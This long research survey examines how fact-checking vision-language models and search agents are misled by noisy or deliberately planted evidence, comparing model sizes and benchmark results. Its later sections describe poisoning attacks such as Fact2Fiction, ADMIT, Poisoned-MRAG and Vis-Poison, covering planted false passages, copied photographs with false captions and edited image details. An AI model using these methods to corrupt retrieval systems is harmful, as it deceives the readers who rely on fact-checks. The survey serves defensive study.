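False text has the most influence when the answer is neither visible in the image nor something the model learned in training. This is usually the case for out-of-context claims, so Yan and colleagues' ranking is plausible for them, though it doesn't hold everywhere. Results are less clear when the image shows the answer. LLaVA-1.6 ignored the false caption on a genuine photograph in Ha and colleagues' test, but followed a false document about two-thirds of the time in Basavaraj and Chandel's. The two tests used different questions and prompts, and the second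 put the false statement under the heading "Retrieved documents", which may have made it seem more authoritative.

A fairer comparison of text and images would keep the false statement constant. Each claim could have one false item, shown as an article, a screenshot of the article, and a photograph staged to suggest the same thing, with the evidence in random order.

### Deciding whether an image is needed

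Retrieved images can lower accuracy even when nobody has polluted them. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) tests this on MOCHEG, a collection of claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. The claims are text only, and the checker must label each one supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Every run included the text that professional fact-checkers had used, so only the images varied.

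| Model | Text only | With fact-checkers' image | With retrieved image | Best choice for each claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.9% | 50.6% | 49.0% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 49.6% | 46.2% | 41.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 63.5% | 63.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 62.0% | 59.6% | 69.2% |

Adding an image lowered accuracy for all four models, and retrieved images lowered it more than images chosen by fact-checkers. Except for Llama, the models lost less than one point with the fact-checkers' images, so these images are better described as giving no benefit than as doing harm. The last column counts a claim as correct if any of the three versions produced the right label. This overstates what a perfect choice of evidence could achieve, because a model whose answers vary by chance also gains from three attempts.

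The researchers looked at 112 claims where adding an image changed whether GPT-4o was right. Adding the image corrected 51 verdicts and made 61 wrong. Two annotators judged 80 of the 112 images unnecessary because they repeated the text or had no bearing on the claim, and these images were more likely to have made the verdict wrong. One of the necessary images was a still from *The Simpsons*, used for a claim about what a character had said. It helped because it showed the character's words as on-screen text.

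The proposed system, AMuFC, uses two models. The Analyzer takes the claim, the text and the image, and generates an assessment of whether the image is needed. The Verifier takes the same inputs and the assessment, and assigns the label. The researchers compared this arrangement with simpler ones.

| What the Verifier receives | Accuracy, fact-checkers' evidence | Accuracy, retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
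| The image, with no assessment | 56.3% | 47.7% |
| The image only if the Analyzer calls it necessary | 57.4% | 49.2% |
| The image and a yes-or-no judgement | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| The image and the written assessment | 61.2% | 54.6% |

Leaving out unnecessary images gained only 1.1 to 1.5 points. Adding the Analyzer's written assessment gained 4.9 to 6.9 points, even though the Verifier still saw every image. The choice of images is therefore probably not the main reason AMuFC works. The Analyzer learned from assessments by GPT-4o, a stronger model, and is instructed to analyse the claim and the text as well as the image, so it may pass on useful reasoning about the claim itself. With the assessment, the Verifier recognised 457 supported claims, up from 205, an increase that seems too large to come from better use of images.

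A checker of image-caption pairs could use the same approach for the pictures it retrieves, though it can't discard the photograph in the claim. The researchers tested AMuFC with irrelevant and redundant images but not with planted ones. Since the Analyzer assesses an image partly by its accompanying text, a false article describing a planted picture could cause it to classify the picture as essential.

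## Comparing large and small models

Within a family of models, the larger version usually keeps more of its correct answers when false text contradicts them. But size alone doesn't make a fact-checker robust. In text-only tests, capable models from 2025 and 2026 lost most of their correct answers after a single false document appeared in their search results. Comparisons between models can mislead, because a weak model has few correct answers to lose.

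### Counting the verdicts that flip

A fair comparison gives every model the same claims, the same evidence in the same order and the same prompt. It then takes the claims that a model judged correctly with clean evidence and counts how many it gets wrong with polluted evidence. If $C$ is the set of claims first judged correctly and $W$ the set judged wrongly after pollution, the flip rate is

$$F = \frac{|C \cap W|}{|C|}.$$

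The drop in accuracy is a different quantity. Let $A$ be the accuracy with clean evidence and $G$ the share of initially wrong verdicts that pollution happens to correct. Then

$$\text{drop} = A F - (1-A)\,G.$$

A model can't lose more accuracy than it started with, and verdicts that change from wrong to right offset some of those that change from right to wrong. For example, a program that labels claims real or fake by tossing a coin would, on average, change half its verdicts when the evidence is polluted, a flip rate of 50%, but its average accuracy would stay the same.

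*DRNOISE* (2026), a text-only benchmark for AI agents that search a collection of documents, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Each agent attempted 100 tasks twice, once with a clean collection and once with a single false document added. The benchmark reports "conditional deference", the share of initially solved tasks where the agent switches to the false document's answer. This is slightly stricter than the flip rate, which also counts switches to other wrong answers.

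| Model | Clean accuracy | With one false document | Drop in points | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B's drop of 7.3 points, by far the smallest, is weak evidence of robustness because the model solved only about 13 tasks to begin with and switched to the false answer on most of them. Its switch rate of 61.3% is also weak evidence. With so few tasks, the rate is uncertain by about 20 points either way, and the tasks that a weak model can solve may be easier than the rest. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 are better to compare because they started within half a point of each other. They then switched at rates of 96.3% and 80.4%, respectively.

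Some verdicts change even when the evidence is not polluted. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a text-only study, compared a small model's verdict from one reading of the evidence with its majority verdict from five readings that differed only in passage order. Only one of the two methods was right on 8% of 300 claims. A test that counts how many verdicts flip under pollution therefore needs a second run on clean evidence as a control, especially for models that often guess.

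### Ordinary search results and three models

In *XFACTA*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) tested how much web search helps VLMs of different strength. They collected 2,400 posts with images from X, dated between January 2024 and April 2025. Half are real posts by CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC, and half are posts that BBC journalists or Community Notes had flagged as false. They ran three models on 240 of the posts, first without evidence and then with eight kinds of search results. Nobody planted evidence in the search results, so the test concerns noisy evidence rather than deliberate pollution.

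The "7B" in Qwen-VL-7B means the model has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but both are much stronger.

| Evidence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 71.7% | 60.8% |
| Text found with the caption | 87.1% | 81.3% | 59.7% |
| Images found with the caption | 81.7% | 77.9% | 62.2% |
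| Text found with the image | 77.9% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| Images found with model-written queries | 69.2% | 71.9% | 55.8% |
| Text found with model-written queries | 77.5% | 77.7% | 56.1% |
| Text found with the caption (DuckDuckGo) | 84.2% | 79.2% | 64.0% |
| Images found with the caption (DuckDuckGo) | 76.3% | 76.7% | 53.0% |
| News found with the caption (DuckDuckGo) | 84.2% | 75.3% | 68.4% |

Text found by searching Google with the caption raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 16.3 points and Gemini's by 9.6, but lowered Qwen-VL-7B's by 1.1. Five of the eight kinds of evidence left Qwen-VL-7B less accurate than no evidence, compared with one for GPT-4o and none for Gemini. Xiao and colleagues' table contradicts their statement that every type of evidence consistently improves accuracy.

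With 240 posts, a one-point difference in accuracy amounts to two or three posts, which is too small to be meaningful. Qwen-VL-7B's largest loss, 7.8 points with images from DuckDuckGo, amounts to about 19 posts. News results, however, raised the small model's accuracy by 7.6 points.

The three models also started with different biases. Without evidence, GPT-4o recognised 90.8% of the fake posts but only 50.8% of the real ones. Text found with the caption raised its recall of real posts to 97.5% and lowered its recall of fakes to 76.7%. Qwen-VL-7B already recognised 76.7% of the real posts without evidence, which left less room for improvement. The text raised that figure to only 82.7% and lowered its recall of fakes from 44.4% to 38.1%. Its higher starting point can't fully explain the small gain, because Gemini started at 78.3% and reached 98.3% with almost no change in its recall of fakes.

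True text can mislead even the strong model, GPT-4o, when a post uses a photograph out of context. GPT-4o detected 93.8% of these posts without evidence, 77.1% with text found through the caption, and 60.4% with text found through queries it wrote itself. Such text may confirm that an event took place without showing where the photograph came from. GPT-4o's average stated confidence on these posts rose from 77 to 88.7 out of 100 as its accuracy fell.

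Using one prompt for every model can skew the comparison. When Xiao and colleagues tried four ways of prompting the models to reason about the evidence, GPT-4o's accuracy varied only between 88.3% and 91.3%, but Qwen-VL-7B's ranged from 54.8% to 67.1%. The choice of prompt could therefore change the small model's measured accuracy by as much as 12 points. Running several prompts and reporting each result would show how much of the gap between models comes from the prompt.

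On the other 2,160 posts, Xiao and colleagues compared two versions of each model, all with evidence and the same prompting method. Accuracy rose from 65% for Qwen's 7B version to 81% for its 72B version, from 83% for GPT-4o-mini to 88.6% for GPT-4o, and from 76.2% to 78.9% for the two Gemini models. Nearly all of Qwen's improvement came from catching more fakes, as recall on them rose from 48.5% to 79.6%. They don't report how these models scored on the same posts without evidence, so the gains may come from better use of evidence, better internal knowledge or both.

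### False text within model families

*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured flips directly. Its dataset, ConText-VQA, contains multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs. The researchers put 2,000 questions to 11 VLMs and kept the 920 that every model answered correctly. They then sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer. Some messages only insisted on the wrong answer, while others supported it with a logical argument, a claim of expertise or emotional language. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the arguments.

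These messages come from the user rather than from retrieved evidence, but the test still shows how models within one family respond to the same false text. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | Bare repetition | Average of the three kinds of argument | All four styles, after up to four messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 79.2% | 66.5% | 81.7% |
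| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.2% | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| InternVL3-1B | 61.8% | 56.6% | 74.1% |
| InternVL3-2B | 28.5% | 42.2% | 56.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 24.4% | 38.9% | 49.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 68.4% | 44.4% | 64.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 25.0% | 46.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.1% | 83.9% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 15.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 83.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.7% | 8.0% | 20.6% |

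In every family, the larger version kept more of its answers after four messages, but for LLaVA-OneVision the difference was only one point. The 7B version of LLaVA-OneVision changed its answers much less often than the 0.5B version in response to bare repetition, but slightly more often in response to arguments. Most of InternVL3's improvement in resistance came between 1B and 2B, and increasing the size to 8B added little.

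Bare repetition mainly tests whether a model gives in to an insistent user. GPT-4o did so on 73.6% of the questions, four times as often as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although it resisted arguments far better. A planted web page gives details or cites an authority, so the results for arguments are probably a better guide to how models handle retrieved evidence. When given arguments, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their answers more often than LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, so a commercial model isn't necessarily harder to mislead than a small open one.

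Message length doesn't explain the flips, because accuracy stayed close to 100% when Zhang and colleagues sent neutral paragraphs of similar length to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o. However, they switched off the models' step-by-step "thinking" mode, which may have made some models easier to mislead.

Keeping only the questions that all 11 models answered correctly makes the comparison fair, since every flip rate is measured on the same questions. It also makes the test easier than fact-checking, because only questions that even the weakest models can answer remain. False text changed 47.9% of answers about which object was in the picture, but 78.1% of answers to questions that needed reasoning or outside knowledge, which are more like checking a news caption.

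### Separating size from training

A comparison of SNIFFER with InstructBLIP, the model it was built on, suggests that training can matter more than size. Yan and colleagues tested both models, along with LLaVA, on NewsCLIPpings with clean and polluted evidence.

The smallest possible flip rate is the drop divided by the clean accuracy, and the actual rate is higher if pollution also corrected some verdicts. The last column shows how much of its advantage over guessing (50%) each model lost.

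| Detector | Clean | Polluted | Drop in points | Smallest possible flip rate | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 57.00% | 49.50% | 7.5 | 13% | all of it |
| InstructBLIP | 63.16% | 45.09% | 18.1 | 29% | all of it |
| SNIFFER | 88.85% | 76.42% | 12.4 | 14% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 87.27% | 77.72% | 9.6 | 11% | 26% |

LLaVA's accuracy fell the least of the four models, but with clean evidence it was only 57%, 7 points above guessing, and polluted evidence reduced it to the level of guessing. A program that knew the answers to 14% of the claims and guessed the rest would also score 57%, and three-quarters of its correct verdicts would be luck.

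InstructBLIP ended below chance. SNIFFER started 25.7 points higher on clean evidence and lost 5.7 points less. Model size can't explain the difference, but training may not be the only cause. SNIFFER also receives the names that Google attaches to the image, and it checks the image and the web text separately. InstructBLIP's score on clean evidence also depends heavily on the test setup, since Qi and colleagues had measured 47.4% for the untrained model.

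This training may help only with claims like those in the training data. SNIFFER was trained on NewsCLIPpings, and it scored only 56.1% when Xiao and colleagues tested it on recent posts from X. Qwen-VL-7B, a general-purpose model without such training, scored 65%. SNIFFER's relatively small drops under pollution, here and on DriftBench, therefore don't show how it would perform on new kinds of claims.

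### Strong models that do their own searching

If size and general ability were enough to make a model robust to polluted evidence, the strongest models should be able to recognise a single false document. The best tests of this use text-only agents, which write their own queries, choose what to read and decide when to stop.

The tasks in *DRNOISE* require an agent to assemble an answer from several records. In one task, the agent must find which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent can work out the right supplier from either of two sets of records, one covering certificates and shipments and the other covering payments and punctuality at the gate, but no record states the answer outright. The false document is a short trade article that names a different supplier.

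Adding such a document lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%, averaged over three runs. In the run that the researchers analysed in detail, the search returned both the false document and at least one truthful record for all 100 tasks, but one record is rarely enough to settle a question. The agent found a complete set of records for only 16 tasks, compared with 45 when the collection was clean. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it often seems to have stopped searching once it had a ready answer.

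Two further runs support this explanation. When the researchers skipped the search and gave GPT-5.4 all the records at once, it solved all 100 tasks. It still solved 91 when they included the false document. In the other run, they replaced one set of records with a document that stated the right answer directly, and GPT-5.4 solved 63 tasks despite the false document, up from 12.

Most image-caption checkers read a fixed list of search results, a setup similar to the run in which GPT-5.4 solved 91 tasks. But that run included every record needed to refute the false document. A web search for a news photograph often returns little usable text, so a checker may have no evidence to contradict a planted page.

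Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, had agents search a fictional world so that internal knowledge could not influence their answers. They used GPT-5 to generate 15,476 articles about fictional laws, companies and events, and wrote 587 questions about them. In the polluted condition, one false article appeared at the top of the first search results. The agents could search again and read as many other articles as they liked.

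| Model | Clean | With one false top result | Drop in points | Smallest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 46.9 | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 31.7 | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 30.6 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 23.4 | 86% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3 | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | – |

Of the four models that could do the task, GPT-5 lost the most points and GPT-4o the fewest. But GPT-4o lost a larger share of its correct answers, at least 86% compared with at least 72% for GPT-5. The scores of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o4-mini and o1-mini, barely dropped because these models answered almost nothing correctly to begin with.

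One question asks for the maximum fine under a fictional law on AI agents. At least four articles put it at $2.5 million, while the false one puts it at $8.7 million and calls the lower figure a common mistake. In a typical failure, GPT-4o read only the false article and reported 90% confidence in its answer. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

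Across the models, average stated confidence stayed high while accuracy fell sharply, so a newsroom that sent only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would miss many of these errors. GPT-5 also did almost no extra checking when the false article was present, averaging 6.6 searches and page visits with it and 6.5 without it. People who used the same search tool on a sample of 50 questions got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable. That sample is small and comes from only one of the four fictional worlds.

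*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence against a simple effect of capability. The study tested agents that write long research reports and counted how often a report adopted a false conclusion planted in the search results. One misleading document raised the average rate from 0% to 54.7%.

With three such documents, the researchers compared models of different overall ability in two agent systems. In DeerFlow, the weakest model adopted the false conclusion in 76% of reports, the middle one in 60% and the strongest, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, in 65%. In WebThinker, the figures were 55%, 50% and 60%, so the strongest model was misled most often. Three models can't establish a trend, but adoption did not fall steadily as ability rose in either system.

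All three models had helped select the planted documents, and each had classified every one as misleading when asked to check it. The agents' failure therefore doesn't mean that the underlying models can't recognise the falsehoods. The agents apparently didn't make the same check when asked to write a report.

### Larger models that answer less often

A larger model can also score lower because it is more cautious. Pavlíček and colleagues gave four open text models the same prepared evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each set mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims, so it was noisy but not deliberately polluted. The models could label a claim supported, refuted, lacking enough information or subject to conflicting evidence.

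The 9B version of Qwen 3.5 was right on 186 claims and the 27B version on 156. Of two other models of about 30B, one from Google's Gemma family was right on 157 claims and one from Nvidia's Nemotron family on 99. The larger Qwen model labeled 151 claims "not enough information", compared with 93 for the smaller one. When it chose another label, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model.

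One claim names two men who went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence describes the attack and the prison sentences but doesn't name the men. The 9B model treated the missing names as a small gap and answered "supported", as the annotators did. The 27B model answered that there wasn't enough information. That answer is arguably more careful, since the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim.

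When the researchers removed the annotators' evidence and left only the unrelated passages, the 27B model was again less likely to reach a definite verdict, doing so on 21 claims compared with 43 for the 9B model. Many of these verdicts were correct, perhaps because the models relied on internal knowledge or because a passage happened to be relevant.

Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong verdict is. Excluding "not enough information" answers, the 9B model gave 153 right verdicts and 50 wrong ones, while the 27B model gave 118 right and 28 wrong. The 9B model therefore gave 35 more right verdicts but also 22 more wrong ones, so the 27B model is the better choice if a wrong verdict does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. The ranking might change for an image-caption checker that must answer "real" or "fake", because it cannot answer "not enough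 information".

The study doesn't show that larger models are worse at reading evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues developed their prompt with the 9B model, compressed all the models to save memory, and switched off their reasoning mode. A different prompt might have made the 27B model answer more often.

### Vision-language models of late 2026

No published study appears to have tested VLMs from the second half of 2026 on image-caption claims with polluted evidence. One of the closest benchmarks, *KnowHal* (August 2026), tests whether VLMs accept misleading questions about pictures. Larger versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 resisted such questions better than smaller ones, and the improvement was especially large for InternVL3.5. But at every size, both families did worst on questions that depend on outside knowledge, which is also needed to check most out-of-context claims.

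Results for misleading questions may not apply to planted search results, since the strong text-only agents failed mainly when they had to find and compare sources themselves. The closest result for false documents comes from Basavaraj and Chandel, who found that Gemini 3.8 Flash made many more errors when given a false document, even though a clear photograph showed the answer. It is unknown how a current VLM would do when the photograph doesn't show the answer and the false document is one of several search results.

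## Attackers who plant evidence for a chosen claim

To make a fact-checker accept a particular false caption, an attacker must plant evidence that the search retrieves and the model accepts. *POISONED-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) states these requirements as two conditions. The planted item must match the search better than the genuine items do, and the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads that item alone.

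Attackers face a third hurdle in fact-checking, because a checker seldom reads a planted item alone. If a claim has attracted attention, the same search usually finds genuine reports about it too, and the planted item has to outweigh them.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much correct text weakens poisoning attacks, mainly in text-only question answering. They ran the same attacks on ordinary collections and on larger versions with extra passages that state the right answer. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that plants machine-written text for a chosen question, succeeded on 62% of questions with one ordinary collection and on 11% with its larger version. Another attack's success rate fell only from 88% to 50%. The extra passages pushed much of the planted text out of the search results and contradicted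 what remained.

### Fact2Fiction and checkers that plan their own searches

An agentic fact-checker breaks a claim into smaller questions and searches for each one, which gives some protection against simple attacks. One test claim is that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A checker may ask who first published the letter and find Scoopertino, a satirical Apple news site. Planted text that only repeats the claim doesn't answer that question, so the search is less likely to return it.

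*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacks fact-checkers that split a claim into smaller questions. The attacker can add short texts to the evidence collection but knows nothing about the checker's internal workings. Before the attack, the attacker can submit the claim and read the checker's verdict and explanation. Fact2Fiction predicts the smaller questions and plants false answers to each.

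The attack targeted DEFAME, InFact and a simple checker that searches once, using the claim itself. All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. DEFAME accepts images, but this test used only text claims and text evidence. The claims came from AVeriTeC, and the researchers kept only those each system had judged correctly before the attack, about 270 per system. An average claim had 823 genuine items in its evidence collection, so a pollution rate of 1% means about 8 added texts and 8% means about 66.

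| Victim | Added texts | Verdict reversed | Any wrong verdict | Planted share of retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 1% | 42.4% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| DEFAME | 8% | 63.6% | 74.7% | 95.1% |
| InFact | 1% | 46.0% | 65.3% | 25.4% |
| InFact | 8% | 59.9% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Simple checker | 1% | 43.4% | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| Simple checker | 8% | 65.7% | 85.3% | 97.5% |

The "verdict reversed" column gives the attack success rate, counting changes from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round. At the 8% rate, planted text made up 95% of what DEFAME retrieved, leaving hardly any genuine evidence to contradict it. The InFact result at 1% is more informative about the third hurdle, because only a quarter of the retrieved evidence was planted and 46% of the verdicts still reversed.

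Breaking the claim into questions helped against PoisonedRAG. At the 8% rate, that attack reversed 57.4% of the simple checker's verdicts but only 42.4% of DEFAME's. Against Fact2Fiction, the two checkers differed by about 2 points.

Some verdicts would probably have changed without any attack, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary. The crudest attack, which planted little more than the claim or a denial of it, reversed 15% to 18% of DEFAME's and InFact's verdicts at the 1% rate. The paper also gives two success rates, 33.5% and 25.2%, for PoisonedRAG against DEFAME at the 1% rate, under what appear to be the same conditions. Fact2Fiction's 9-point lead over PoisonedRAG in that test is therefore uncertain, but its 21-point lead at the 8% rate is harder to explain by chance.

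Replacing the retriever, the model that ranks evidence by relevance, with a stronger one more than four times as large barely helped. At the 1% rate, Fact2Fiction still succeeded 40.9% of the time on DEFAME and 46.0% on InFact. This is unsurprising, because text written for a particular claim is relevant to it.

Changing the model that reads the evidence made a larger difference. When DEFAME ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, attack success fell to about 25% at the 1% rate and 46% at the 8% rate. These versions also retrieved a smaller share of planted text, perhaps because they wrote different search queries, so better judgement may not explain all of the improvement.

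Fact2Fiction also uses the checker's explanations to work out which parts of a claim matter most to the verdict, and plants more text about those parts. When He and colleagues spread the text evenly instead, success against InFact at the 1% rate dropped from 46.0% to 33.6%. At the 8% rate it dropped by only 3 points, since there was enough text to cover every part of the claim. Withholding explanations would deprive attackers of this information, but readers and editors need the explanations to judge whether a verdict is sound.

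### ADMIT and a single planted passage

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the third hurdle more directly. Their text-only study covers 11 language models, four retrievers and four sets of claims: general knowledge, science, climate and health. The attacker adds one to five passages per claim without access to the checker's retriever or language model. Before planting a passage, the attacker tries it on a substitute checker alongside opposing evidence. Wu and colleagues count only full reversals as successes, so a change to "not enough information" is a failure.

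The paper's main result is an average attack success rate of 86%, with less than one planted passage per million in the collection. That average is close to the success rates when the attacker planted five passages and the model read five, which were 90% for open models, 86% for reasoning models and 84% for commercial ones. In those runs, the search found nearly all the planted passages, so the models read almost no others, and we can't learn much from either number about the effect of honest evidence.

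When the model read ten passages, at least five of which were genuine search results, success was 80% for open models, 67% for reasoning models and 65% for commercial ones. The next table shows three of the models in this harder setting, with each figure averaged over the four sets of claims.

| Model | 1 planted passage | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 54% | 61% | 68% |
| o1-mini | 48% | 55% | 62% | 63% |
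| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 67% | 71% | 78% |

One planted passage among ten reversed more than a third of GPT-4o's verdicts. Adding a second passage raised the attack's success rate by 7 to 16 points, and further passages usually added less. An attacker therefore doesn't need to fill most of the search results, although planting more passages helps.

How the attacker prepares the passage also affects how many verdicts are reversed. An older method generates false text without testing it against opposing evidence. When one of ten passages was planted this way, the method reversed 19% of GPT-4o's verdicts, half as many as ADMIT.

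The genuine passages in these tests are ordinary search results, and some may have contained little about the claim, so a model may have had only one or two passages that contradicted the planted text, rather than nine. Neither ADMIT nor Fact2Fiction separates accepted false claims from rejected true ones in its main results, so the effect on precision and recall is unknown.

The models also had no reliable information about sources. One planted passage begins with "Reuters" and a year, then describes an investigation that never took place. A checker with access to the page's address would have evidence that the passage might be fake. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems use the publisher and date to judge credibility and that their study covers only the text.

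### Planted photographs with false descriptions

Poisoned-MRAG applies the same kind of attack to collections of images and text. A user supplies a photograph and a question, such as which building it shows, and the system searches for similar image-text pairs. Liu and colleagues took 50 questions from each of two collections, of about 482,000 and 335,000 pairs, and planted five false pairs per question. They tested eight VLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

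In the simplest version, the attacker copies the user's photograph and attaches a false description. On the larger collection, the eight models gave the attacker's answer to an average of 98% of questions, and accuracy fell from 94% to 2%. A second version uses generated pictures that match the false text. It succeeded on 90% of questions, but the attacker needs full access to the search model to adjust the pictures.

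The system read only three pairs, so the five planted ones could fill all three places. When it read more pairs than the attacker had planted, the attack's success rate fell sharply for the generated pictures but stayed above 80% for the copied photographs. In another test, the researchers removed duplicate images from the collections, which left one planted copy among the three pairs. The attack still succeeded on 54% of questions with one collection and 78% with the other.

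The version with copied photographs is more worrying for image-caption checkers, because an attacker can match the claim's photograph without any special access to the search model. Ha and colleagues' MM-PoisonRAG attack likewise showed that pairing false text with a matching picture can get the text retrieved.

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) uses no false text. The attacker controls one image per question but none of the words attached to it. The image is a genuine photograph with one detail changed, such as the number of toes on a rooster's foot. A search model still matches it to questions about roosters, and an automatic caption may not mention the feet. A model that has to count the toes relies on the part of the image that the attacker changed.

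The system retrieved one image from a collection of 30,000 and passed only that image to the model. Across six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded on 40% to 65% of 1,260 questions, depending on the model, collection and search method. When the search returned the edited image, the average success rate was about 70%.

Even when a model had answered a question correctly without any image, it gave the attacker's answer 62% of the time on average after seeing the edited image. Colour changes succeeded most often, at 87%, and changes to the layout of a scene least often, at 54%. Changes to signs succeeded 79% of the time, which matters for news photographs because a street sign or placard may be the only visible clue to the picture's location.

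Reading three images instead of one lowered average success only from 70.6% to 63.1%. But this is a weak test of whether genuine evidence can counter planted evidence, because the collections consist of everyday photographs and the other two images probably rarely showed the particular bird or building in the question.

Results from question answering don't carry over directly to fact-checking. In Poisoned-MRAG, each question has one corresponding image-text pair in the collection, whereas a widely reported event may have dozens of honest accounts. A question-answering model reduced to guessing will also rarely give the exact wrong answer an attacker chose, but a fact-checker guessing between two labels may give the wrong one half the time.

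Planting evidence is easier against a fact-checker than against other systems because the attacker doesn't have to guess what users will ask. A false caption circulates in public before anyone checks it, and the attacker may have written it, so the attacker can plant evidence for its exact wording and photograph.

### Whether planted pages would rank on the web

In all these attacks, the planted items start out inside a collection that the system searches. The system still has to retrieve them, whereas Yan and colleagues put false items straight into the model's evidence, but they never have to appear in a public search engine's results. In the Fact2Fiction test, Google had found the genuine evidence for each claim in advance, and the researchers then added their texts to it. To match the 1% rate, a real attacker would need to get about eight pages into Google's results. He and colleagues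 point out that the AVeriTeC collections include pages from sites where anyone can post. An attacker could therefore plausibly publish a page, but it may still rank too low for a checker to find it.

Edited images also become harder to retrieve as a collection grows. In one Vis-Poison test, when GPT-5.4 wrote the captions used for search, the system retrieved the edited image for 89.1% of questions from a collection of 1,000 and for 72.0% from one of 30,000. Image indexes for the whole web are far larger. If an edited image succeeds 70% of the time once retrieved, the overall success rate is about 50% when the search returns it for 72% of questions, but only 7% when that share falls to 10%. The 10% is hypothetical, because none of these studies measured retrieval on a live search engine.

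Attackers may benefit because some retrievers favour AI-written text. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that contain human-written passages and AI-written versions with the same meaning. They weighted the top five results by rank and subtracted the AI-written share from the human-written share. A score of −0.2 means AI text made up 60% of the weighted results and human text 40%.

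Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on passages that people had marked as relevant to a query. They tended to rank AI text above human text on all 14 datasets, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. On climate claims, their scores ranged from −0.08 to −0.31, so AI text took between 54% and 66% of the weighted places. Results for the other eight were mixed, and some clearly tended to rank human text higher.

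Training on such relevance labels appears to cause much of the preference. Huang and colleagues trained three of the other retrievers on them and found that all three shifted towards AI text. The passages that people had marked as relevant tended to have more predictable wording, and AI text is also more predictable than human writing. A retriever can therefore learn to reward that style along with relevance.

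*Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) found that models that search for images using text queries ranked AI-generated images above real ones, even though the generated images matched the query no better. It also found that training on a mixture of real and generated images made this preference stronger. Both the generators and the search models have changed since then, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

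Neither study used a live search engine. Public search engines also rank pages using signals such as links and a site's reputation, which may outweigh a small preference for a writing style. The preference could matter more inside a fact-checker that downloads many pages and ranks their passages with its own retriever.

### The Pravda network and gaps in reliable coverage

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is the best-known real case of web pollution that may target AI systems. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a language model, the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. The sites mostly copy material from other sources, which include Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

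The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning publishing material aimed at language models rather than human readers. Its account in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes influence over chatbots only as a "potential intent", and the purpose of these public articles remains an inference.

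NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

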